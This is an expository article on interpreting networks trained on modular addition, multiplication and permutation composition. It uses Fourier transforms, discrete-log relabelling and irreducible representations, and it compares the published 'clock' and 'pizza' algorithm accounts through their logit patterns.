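Suppose that a network's logits depend only on d = a + b − c, so that L(a, b, c) = g(d) for some function g. Transform the table over all three variables, writing each sine and cosine pair as one complex exponential, with frequency j for a, k for b and l for c. Substituting a = d − b + c splits the transform into three separate sums:

$$\sum_{a,b,c} g(a+b-c)\,e^{-2\pi i(ja+kb+lc)/p} = \sum_d g(d)\,e^{-2\pi i jd/p}\;\sum_b e^{-2\pi i(k-j)b/p}\;\sum_c e^{-2\pi i(l+j)c/p}$$

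A complex wave sums to zero over one or more whole cycles, so the sum over b vanishes unless k = j, and the sum over c vanishes unless l = −j. Of the 1,442,897 possible terms, only the 113 with matching frequencies can be nonzero. The derivation assumes nothing about the network except that its logits depend only on a + b − c. The frequencies match because of that symmetry, whether the network rotates angles, counts upwards or looks up the answer.

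A lookup table shows this most clearly. Let the table give the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0. Its Fourier form is

$$L(a,b,c) = \frac{1}{113} + \frac{2}{113}\sum_{k=1}^{56}\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

At the right answer, all 56 cosines equal 1 and the total is 1. At any other answer, they add up to −1/2 and the total is 0. A perfect lookup table is therefore an equally weighted sum of cosines at every frequency, even though it contains no trigonometry. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of table as the generalising solution in a simulation of grokking. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) uses the same property of the target table to calculate a network's training loss in terms of frequencies.

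Five of the lookup table's 56 equal cosines explain 5/56 of its variance, or 8.9%. If a network has stored only the 30% of questions it trained on, and its logits on all other questions are flat, five frequencies explain about 0.3 × 8.9%, or 2.7%. If it is just as confident in random answers to those other questions, the figure is about 0.3² × 8.9%, or 0.8%. Fuentes and colleagues reported baseline values of 0.96% and 2.8% early in training. Memorisation alone could account for nearly all of both values, so they are not evidence that the final circuit had begun to form.

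The sparsity of a spectrum is therefore informative. Five frequencies explain 95% of the variance for the trained network, but only 8.9% for the lookup table. But the task doesn't force a network's spectrum to be sparse. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, when trained to their theoretical optimum, use every frequency, with each neuron specialising in one. A trained network with 2,944 neurons, adding four numbers modulo 47, did use them all. So a sparse spectrum is evidence against a plain lookup table, but a dense one isn't evidence for it. A dense spectrum can also result from choosing the wrong transform, as Nguyen (2026) found for multiplication in *The Discrete-Log Clock*.

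Departures from the a + b − c form are informative too, because the symmetry doesn't dictate them. Suppose that a network's confidence varies with the distance between its inputs, so that a wave in a − b multiplies each cosine:

$$\cos\big(w_m(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) = \tfrac12\cos\big(w_{k+m}a + w_{k-m}b - w_k c\big) + \tfrac12\cos\big(w_{k-m}a + w_{k+m}b - w_k c\big)$$

The frequencies of a and b no longer match. Terms like these can distinguish two algorithms that both always give the right answer.

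Such departures can be large in networks that add well. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, the fit explained 57% of the variance for the standard training method and at most 90% for any other, although all the networks answered at least 97% of unseen questions correctly. The unexplained part correlated only weakly (0.235) between networks with different random starts, so Sager and colleagues found little sign of a second algorithm common to all of them. Nanda and colleagues fitted 27 further networks with varied settings, and 23 had an FVE between 84% and 99%. Three of the other four, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had FVEs of 71% to 74%.

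The fourth had an FVE of only 63.9%, although it answered over 99.95% of unseen questions correctly. It had two key frequencies, 38 and 41. At those frequencies, a single wave in a + b explained 94% of the variance on average, so most of the missing variance must be elsewhere. It may be at frequencies that weren't counted as key, or in each question's average logit if that wasn't subtracted first.

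A high FVE can also be misleading. Sager and colleagues generated an artificial table from the formula for the rival pizza algorithm, and the a + b − c cosines still explained 81% of the table's variance.

### Spectra of single modules

The logit table describes the whole network, but the same transform can also show what individual modules contribute. The modules' outputs add up in the residual stream, so multiplying one module's output by the unembedding matrix gives its partial logits, the amounts by which it directly raises or lowers each answer's logit.

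Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied this to GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019 with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260, until it answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly. This is ordinary addition, so the sums don't wrap around. For each test question, they took the Fourier transform of each module's partial logits across the candidate answers from 0 to 520. They then averaged the sizes of the waves over the test questions for the last 15 layers.

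Among the faster waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave of period 2 raises every second number, so it can favour even answers over odd ones, and a wave of period 10 can favour answers with a particular last digit. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 mainly raised the even numbers, while the attention module in layer 40 had its strongest waves at periods 5 and 10. The MLPs also had strong slow waves, which form a broad hump around the right answer. Adding the five largest waves in the final logits was enough to pick out 108.

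Like the norms in step 4, the averaged sizes discard the position of each wave. A module that raised the logits of even numbers on every question would therefore have the same peak at period 2 as one that computed whether the sum was even. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by keeping only the period-2 wave in the modules' outputs. The model then got the parity of the answer right 99.59% of the time, so the wave's position does depend on whether the sum is even.

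They found similar peaks in two other language models, Phi-2 and GPT-J, which had no extra training and were given only four worked examples in the prompt. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on the addition questions alone had no such peaks. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right one. We would expect such errors from a model that finds the approximate answer but lacks the high-frequency components needed to distinguish neighbouring numbers.

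Partial logits measure only a module's direct effect on the answer. A module in an early layer may compute something essential that later modules use, yet leave no trace in its own partial logits. Taking the Fourier transform of the activations themselves avoids this limitation. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) transforms the activations before, within and after the second layer's MLP in a transformer that adds three numbers modulo 23. Terms with the same frequency in all three inputs grew steadily from the MLP's input to its output, while the constant term shrank, which suggests that much of the combining of the three numbers happens in this MLP.

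## Choosing a transform that fits the task

The waves that suit modular addition can make an orderly network look disordered when the task has a different structure, as researchers found with multiplication modulo a prime.

### Multiplication modulo a prime

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. Networks that learned addition had a few strong frequencies in their embeddings. Networks that learned multiplication used every frequency about equally, with stronger cosines than sines. Furuta and colleagues concluded that multiplication requires every frequency.

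One of their own experiments suggested that the two tasks have more in common. They took a network trained on addition and retrained only its embedding and unembedding on multiplication. With little training data, this network learned faster than one trained from scratch, and transfer from multiplication to addition also worked. Freezing the embedding and retraining the rest made learning harder. We would expect these results if the network used the same method for both tasks but needed the numbers in a different order.

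The discrete logarithm supplies that order. Take p = 7, start from 1, and keep multiplying by 3 and taking the remainder. This gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so every non-zero number appears once. A number's discrete logarithm is how many multiplications it takes to reach it:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

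We can multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7 by adding their base-3 logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which leaves 3 when divided by 6, and 3 is the logarithm of 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 leaves 6 when divided by 7. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore equivalent to adding their logarithms modulo 6. Every prime has at least one number, called a primitive root, that can serve as the base, as 3 does here.

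For the network, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 113 is therefore the same task as adding modulo 112, as Power and colleagues pointed out. Zero is the exception because it has no logarithm. Furuta and colleagues included zero, as did *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which notes that multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 113 has the same kind of Fourier decomposition as addition.

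Nguyen trained a network to multiply nonzero numbers modulo 113, with the architecture and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. He then analysed it twice, first with the numbers in their ordinary order and then with them ordered by their discrete logarithms to base 3.

| Measure | Ordinary order | Discrete-log order |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the embedding | None | 2, 8, 47 and 56 |
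| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Inverse participation ratio (roughly, how many frequencies share the energy) | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

In follow-up runs on ten primes from 59 to 113, the networks had between four and seven key frequencies in discrete-log order. About 80% of the seeds tried at p = 113 produced networks that used this mechanism, and Nguyen does not explain what the other networks did.

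The ordinary spectrum looked so flat because the ordinary transform spreads a single discrete-log frequency across every ordinary frequency. If a sine and cosine have equal strength at one frequency in discrete-log order, and we put the numbers back in ordinary order and transform them modulo 113, the pair has exactly the same combined strength at all 56 frequencies. This follows from a classical result on Gauss sums.

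Furuta and colleagues' networks probably show a cosine bias because they rely mostly on even frequencies. The logarithms of a and 113 − a always differ by 56, half of the full cycle of 112. A wave with an even frequency completes a whole number of cycles in 56 steps, so it has the same value at both numbers and its ordinary transform contains only cosines, while an odd frequency gives only sines. The networks would still need at least one odd frequency to distinguish an answer c from p − c, and Nguyen's network has only one, 47.

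### Measuring sparsity

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, here measures how unequally a spectrum's strength is divided among its frequencies. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the norms of the n frequencies and $\bar{x}$ for their mean. The coefficient is the average difference over all pairs of norms, divided by twice the mean:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\,\bar{x}} \sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|$$

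A flat spectrum has a Gini coefficient of 0. A spectrum with four equal peaks among 56 frequencies and zeros elsewhere scores 1 − 4/56, or 0.93. Faint noise is enough to explain why Nguyen's 0.58 is so much lower. If each of the other 52 frequencies had a norm just 4% as large as a peak's, the score would fall to 0.59. The same spectrum would score 0.91 if the coefficient were calculated from squared norms. Gini coefficients from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same number of frequencies and made the same choice about squaring.

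Furuta and colleagues proposed two other measures. One is the share of sine and cosine coefficients that are more than half as large as the largest. The other is the average, across frequencies, of the ratio of the weaker to the stronger of the sine and cosine coefficients. They found the second more useful for multiplication, but it measures the balance between sines and cosines, so a low value does not mean the network uses few frequencies.

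### Relabelling a logit table

Nguyen's evidence comes from the embedding and the neurons. He derives a formula for the logits but does not report fitting it to the network's actual logits. Anyone with the logit table could do this. Write α, β and γ for the discrete logarithms of a, b and c, and reorder all three axes of the table. Its 1,404,928 numbers keep their values, so accuracy and loss do not change. The formula predicts

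$$L(a,b,c) \approx \sum_{k \in \{2,8,47,56\}} A_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)}{112}\Big)$$

If the prediction is right, four weights should explain most of the variance. A fit with cosines of a + b − c in ordinary order would explain almost none of it, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had memorised its answers. Reordering could not make a memorised table look sparse, because a perfect lookup table for multiplication has equal strength at every frequency in discrete-log order, just as a perfect lookup table for addition does in ordinary order.

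The shift test also has a version for multiplication. Multiplying a by 3 and b by 38 leaves the product unchanged, because 3 × 38 = 114, which is 1 modulo 113. If this change leaves the logits the same on every question, they depend on the inputs only through their product. This test needs no transform, so it is a good first test.

### When some numbers have no inverse

The discrete logarithm works only if every number has an inverse, a number you can multiply it by to get 1. If the modulus is not prime, some numbers have no inverse. For example, 3 has no inverse modulo 15 because 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so no multiplication can recover both 4 and 14 from 12. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this case with a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165, or 3 × 5 × 11.

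They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Since 165 has no repeated prime factor, each class has its own substitute for 1 and its own local inverses. For example, modulo 15, the class with divisor 3 is {3, 6, 9, 12}. Multiplying any of these by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 acts as 1. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. Each class can therefore have its own Fourier transform, although the larger ones need two or three coordinates instead of a single logarithm.

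In the original order, some bands in the embedding's spectrum were hard to interpret. After sorting, a few frequencies in each class held most of the energy. Chen and colleagues then used these frequencies to predict the logits. The table leaves out the three smallest classes.

| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in the class | Key frequencies | Embedding energy they hold | Logit variance explained |
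|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |

The embedding result is most convincing for the largest class, where a flat spectrum would put only 10% of the energy in 8 of the 79 frequencies. In the smallest class shown, it would put 57% in 4 of the 7. However, the logit fit is weakest for the largest class, which suggests that the network also does something there that the fit doesn't capture. The fit compares only candidate answers in the correct class, so it does not test how the network finds that class. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention does this, because one head's attention changes in blocks that match the classes, but they acknowledge that all their evidence is correlational.

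### Permutations and irreducible representations

Some tasks can't be turned into addition by relabelling. A permutation is a rearrangement of a set of items, and five items have 120 permutations. The composition of two permutations, written ab, applies b and then a. The order matters. For example, swapping the items in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. Addition gives the same result in either order, so no relabelling can turn composition into addition.

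Permutations form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For groups like this, irreducible representations take the place of waves. A representation assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their composition. For example, if three items label the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of the labels is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones that act on separate coordinates. For addition modulo a prime, the irreducible representations are rotations by the angle $w_k a$, one for each frequency, and a trivial one that assigns 1 to every element.

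Permutations of five items have seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A matrix of size d has d² coefficients. The total is 120, one for each permutation, so this transform loses no information either. The two representations that matter most here are the sign representation and the standard representation. The sign representation is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The standard representation treats permutations as rotations and reflections of a four-dimensional shape with five corners, the counterpart of the triangle.

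### Two accounts of similar networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention to compose permutations of five items. They proposed an algorithm with three steps, where ρ(a) is the matrix for a:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. The logit for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which occurs when c = ab.

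For modular addition the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues first tested their account on the logits alone. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance, and the other representations contributed nothing. The same two representations accounted for nearly all of the embeddings. They also recovered the matrix ρ(ab) from the neurons, and removing the part for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

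Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where multiplying matrices means multiplying +1 and −1. They found that neurons respond to cosets, which are equal-sized sets of permutations that share some property. One coset, for example, contains the 24 permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 1.

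A simplified neuron shows how this works. Suppose that b moves the item in place 5 to place i, and that a moves the item in place j to place 1. The neuron adds two numbers:

| Place (i or j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from b, given i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from a, given j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The inputs cancel exactly when i = j, which means ab moves the item in place 5 to place 1. If the neuron is active, ab certainly does not do this. If the sum is negative, ReLU sets it to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing places, and together they identify any permutation.

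Both teams found that the weights and activations concentrate on a few irreducible representations, that the logits correlate with the traces, and that removing the relevant parts destroys performance. This evidence doesn't show which team's explanation is correct. In the standard representation, the trace for a candidate c is the number of items that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts the cosets shared by ab and c gets the same number, apart from the constant.

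Recovering ρ(ab) from the neurons also doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. A permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 grid of ones and zeros, where each entry records whether the permutation sends place i to place j. This is equivalent to recording whether it belongs to each of the 25 cosets. The standard representation is a linear function of that grid, so a network that had worked out the coset memberships would contain ρ(ab) even if it had never multiplied two matrices.

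The neurons' inputs separate the accounts better. Stander and colleagues measured the variance of each neuron's input within the cosets as a fraction of its total variance. For most neurons the fraction was below one in a million, which the matrix account does not predict. Neurons tied to the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons tied to different but related cosets, even though such neurons often share a representation.

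### Combining the accounts and verifying them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a small set of points that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation, these can be the five corners $v_1, \dots, v_5$ of the four-dimensional shape. There is at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners, and their combined contribution to the logits is

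$$L(a,b,c) \propto -\sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big[u\cdot(v_i - v_j)\big]\;\big(v_i \cdot \rho(g)\,v_j\big), \qquad g = a^{-1} c\, b^{-1}$$

where u is a fixed direction that the network learns. The second factor is large when g moves corner j to corner i, so each such move costs the candidate c a penalty, set by the first factor. When c is the right answer, g leaves every corner in place. Only the pairs with i = j then match, and their penalty is zero because $v_i - v_j = 0$. Any other candidate moves some corners. If the corners are all at different positions along u, at least one of these moves must go up, which makes the penalty positive. The right answer therefore has the highest logit, without any general matrix multiplication.

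Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has the form their account requires if and only if it belongs to a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets, the two properties reported earlier. Their account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than the other four-dimensional one. The standard representation needs only 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs 10² = 100 because its smallest suitable set of points has ten members.

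To verify the account, they wrote a program that uses a proposed explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Running all 14,400 questions gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should give a nearly exact guarantee with less computation. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the correct logit's lead over the next highest. It then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ at most from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must answer correctly.

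They tried this on 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and checking it was about three times faster than running the network on every question. For about half of the networks, it gave no guarantee. Many of these networks visibly departed from the explanation. In some, for instance, certain pairs of corners had no neuron. A program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network. This counts against the coset account as a complete explanation but does not refute it, because a better translation of it into a proof might give a better guarantee.

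Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments in which Stander and colleagues altered their networks. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, for example, lowered the loss, as the coset account predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated the alterations on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, addition modulo 53 has no useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset method. Every alteration still changed performance in the same direction as in the original experiments.

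### A procedure for choosing a transform

1. **List the task's symmetries.** Find the changes to the inputs that leave the answer alone, and check whether every element has an inverse and whether order matters. For permutations, replacing (a, b) with (ah, h⁻¹b) never changes the answer, whatever h is. Run the matching shift test on the logits.
2. **Derive the basis from the symmetries.** If order doesn't matter and every element has an inverse, relabel the elements so that the operation becomes addition, with more than one coordinate if necessary, and use waves. If order matters, use irreducible representations. If some elements have no inverse, sort the elements into classes first.
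3. **Compare sparsity across bases.** Choose the measure in advance and apply it to the ordinary basis as well as the derived one. Compare each result with what a structureless network would give. In a random embedding for permutations of five items, the standard representation would hold about 16/120 of the variance, or 13%. In Chughtai and colleagues' network it held 93%.
4. **Guard against searching for sparsity.** Sorting the numbers by one neuron's activity turns that activity into a steady rise, and a straight ramp has about 61% of its variance at the lowest frequency, whatever the neuron does. A basis chosen because it looks sparse therefore needs testing on data that played no part in the choice, such as the logits or a network trained from another seed. Random relabellings and untrained networks provide further checks.

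Nguyen reports no test with random relabellings, but his ordering follows from the task. There are 48 primitive roots modulo 113, and choosing a different one only renumbers the frequencies, so he could not have made the spectrum sparser by trying them all. Stander and colleagues did search, comparing each neuron with the cosets of all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five items. Such a search must exclude the subgroup containing only the identity, because each of its cosets is a single permutation and so always has zero variance. With so many comparisons, chance could produce a borderline score, but it does not plausibly explain ratios below one in a million.

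Failing to find a sparse basis is harder to interpret. Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern for polynomials that don't factorise, but they had found no sparse pattern for multiplication either.

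## Telling two algorithms apart by their logits

Two networks can use the same few waves but combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to identify a network's algorithm largely from patterns in its logits. They proposed the "pizza" algorithm as an alternative to Nanda and colleagues' clock algorithm and worked out how the logits of the two should differ.

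Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary learned attention. Model A has constant attention, so it copies from both numbers with a weight of 1, whatever the numbers are. Each model has a width of 128, four heads and 512 neurons, and was trained on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs. The input is "a b", with no equals sign, and the model outputs its answer at the position of b. They concluded that Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock algorithm. One sentence in their paper swaps the two labels, but all the paper's measurements fit the assignment given here.

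### What each algorithm predicts

Both algorithms begin by placing the two numbers on a circle, at $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $E_b = (\cos wb, \sin wb)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for a key frequency k. The clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, so the logit of each candidate answer c is

$$L_{\text{clock}}(a,b,c) = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Learned attention can do this multiplication, but constant attention can only add. The pizza algorithm therefore starts from the midpoint of the two points, which the sum-to-product identities put at

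$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The sum a + b determines a line through the centre of the circle, and the difference a − b determines where on that line the midpoint falls. If the first cosine is negative, the midpoint is on the far side of the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle removes this ambiguity, because opposite directions differ by 180°, which doubles to 360°. Doubling also turns w(a+b)/2 into w(a+b), the angle of the answer.

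Neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU supplies because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Writing t for w(a+b)/2,

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| = \frac{\cos 2t}{|\cos t| + |\sin t|}$$

The denominator is always between 1 and 1.41, so the left side has the right sign and at least 71% of the right size. Rotating the axes by 45° gives a similar approximation to sin 2t. Real networks use more terms. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found that about 44 neurons contribute to this approximation for a single circle.

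The absolute values keep the midpoint's distance from the centre as a multiplier, so the final logits are approximately

$$L_{\text{pizza}}(a,b,c) = \Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Take frequency 3 and three pairs that all add up to 17 modulo 59:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Direction after doubling | Correct logit, clock | Correct logit, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
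| 10 and 7 | 155.6° | 311.2° | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 and 15 | 335.6° | 311.2° | 1 | 0.48 |
| 43 and 33 | 155.6° | 311.2° | 1 | 0.03 |

The angle of 17 is 311.2°, so both algorithms rank it first for every pair. They differ in how strongly they favour it.

### Looking only at correct logits

The table shows why Zhong and colleagues focused on correct logits. When c = a + b, the cosine that the two formulas share equals 1, so the clock formula gives the same value for every question, while the pizza formula gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. This also holds with several frequencies, because a weighted sum of clock terms is still constant and a weighted sum of pizza terms still depends only on a − b.

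"The Clock and the Pizza" arranges the correct logits in a grid with one row for each value of a − b and one column for each value of a + b. Model A's logits were roughly constant along each row but differed between rows, as the pizza formula predicts. Model B's grid had no such pattern. Repeating this test requires only the logit table.

The test can't identify the last step of the computation. Instead of doubling the angle, a network could compare the midpoint with half the angle of each candidate and take the absolute value, giving

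$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\;\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b-c)}{2}\Big)\Big|$$

The logits of correct answers would be the same as before, and only the logits of wrong answers would differ. Zhong and colleagues mention this variant but say it is uncommon in trained networks.

Many different circuits could produce the factor in a − b, provided they start by adding the two points with equal weight. "The Clock and the Pizza" proves that any linear combination of the two points' coordinates that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a−b)/2) multiplied by some function of a + b. For this reason, the paper defines the pizza algorithm by its output pattern and not by the circuit that produces it. Under that definition, logits can show that a network uses the pizza algorithm without showing how its neurons implement it.

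Each question's logits are defined only up to an added constant, so correct logits from different questions can be compared only after fixing that constant. Subtracting each question's average logit would do this without changing either formula's predictions, which already average to zero over the 59 candidates. It would also prevent a constant that happened to vary with a − b from being mistaken for evidence of the pizza algorithm. The paper's definitions don't include this step.

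### Nearly opposite inputs

The pizza algorithm fails when the two points are exactly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre and has no direction. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at frequency 3, numbers that differ by 10 are only about 3° from opposite. The factor is then only 0.03, so small errors elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

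Other circles can compensate, because the frequency determines which pairs are nearly opposite. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Their pizza factors at four differences are:

| Difference between a and b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

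The last row gives the lowest total for any difference. With three equally weighted circles, the weakest correct logit is therefore about 30% of the strongest, compared with under 3% for one circle.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call circle isolation. They kept only two principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In each pair they kept, the 59 numbers formed a circle. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy didn't vary with a − b. With the first six components, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%. Zhong and colleagues also report an accuracy of 99.7% for Model A with its three main circles, but don't explain why this is higher than 91.4%.

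They then compared all of Model A's logits, for right and wrong answers alike, with the two formulas:

| Isolated circle | Variance explained by the clock formula | Variance explained by the pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| k = 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| k = 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The clock formula's 75% does not mean that Model A is three-quarters clock. The pizza factor can be written as a sum of waves in a − b, beginning

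$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big| \approx 0.64 + 0.42\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)$$

Multiplying this by the shared cosine gives

$$L_{\text{pizza}} \approx 0.64\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) + 0.21\cos\big(w(2a-c)\big) + 0.21\cos\big(w(2b-c)\big)$$

The first term is the clock formula, and it explains 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in an ideal pizza's logits. The pizza formula would likewise explain 81% of the variance in an ideal clock's logits. The evidence that Model A uses the pizza algorithm is that the pizza formula explains 99% of the variance in its logits. The paper reports these fits only for Model A.

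Circle isolation requires changing the network's weights, but the expansion suggests a test that needs only the logit table. The two extra terms, which are absent from ideal clock logits, account for another 18% of the variance in ideal pizza logits. Each depends on only one of the inputs, at twice the frequency of c.

### Companion circles

Model A also has three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main circles. On such a circle, the midpoint's direction is already w(a+b), so the network doesn't need to double the angle. The companion's contribution is

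$$L_{\text{companion}}(a,b,c) = -\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Its correct logit is close to 1 when a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, and −1 when they coincide. It therefore helps most where the main circle is weakest. Write x for the main circle's factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Adding the companion at half strength gives a correct logit of

$$x + \tfrac12(1 - 2x^2) = \tfrac12 + x - x^2$$

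As x goes from 0 to 1, this stays between 0.5 and 0.75.

The companion formula explained about 97% of the variance once the companion circles were isolated, but these circles matter little in the finished network. Model A is 100% accurate with all six circles, 99.7% accurate without the companions, and 16.7% accurate with the companions alone. In a constant-attention network stopped after 600 passes over the training data, removing a companion lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that companions form early to compensate for the main circles' weak points, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

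Strong companions would make the pizza pattern harder to see, because they cancel the terms that distinguish it from the clock pattern. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network with constant attention in which this seems to have happened. The clock formula fitted the network's complete logits better than the pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86).

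### Gradient symmetricity

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two scores. The first, gradient symmetricity, measures whether small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit in the same way. The gradient $\partial L/\partial E_a$ lists how fast the logit changes as each coordinate of a's embedding changes. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

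$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \frac{\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial E_a}\cdot\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial E_b}}{\Big|\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial E_a}\Big|\,\Big|\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial E_b}\Big|}$$

Here S is a random sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c.

The score is exactly 1 for an ideal pizza. Its logits depend on the embeddings only through their sum, so moving either embedding has the same effect. For an ideal clock, write the logit in terms of the embeddings' coordinates:

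$$L = (E_{a,x}E_{b,x} - E_{a,y}E_{b,y})\cos wc + (E_{a,x}E_{b,y} + E_{a,y}E_{b,x})\sin wc$$

Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_a} = \big(\cos w(c-b),\, \sin w(c-b)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial E_b} = \big(\cos w(c-a),\, \sin w(c-a)\big)$$

The arrows for a and b have length 1 and meet at an angle of w(a−b), so the cosine between them is cos(w(a−b)). This cosine is 1 when a = b, is close to −1 when the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, and averages 0 over all pairs.

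Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%. Model A's score is weak evidence about which algorithm it learned, because constant attention adds the two numbers' vectors with equal weight before they reach the neurons. The only asymmetry comes from the residual stream at the last position, which already contains b's vector. Unless Model A relied on that extra copy, it would score close to 100% whatever algorithm it learned.

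Model B's score of 0.33 rules out a pure pizza, but it is also well above 0, the ideal score for a clock. Sampling 100 combinations from an ideal clock would give a standard error of at most 0.07, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

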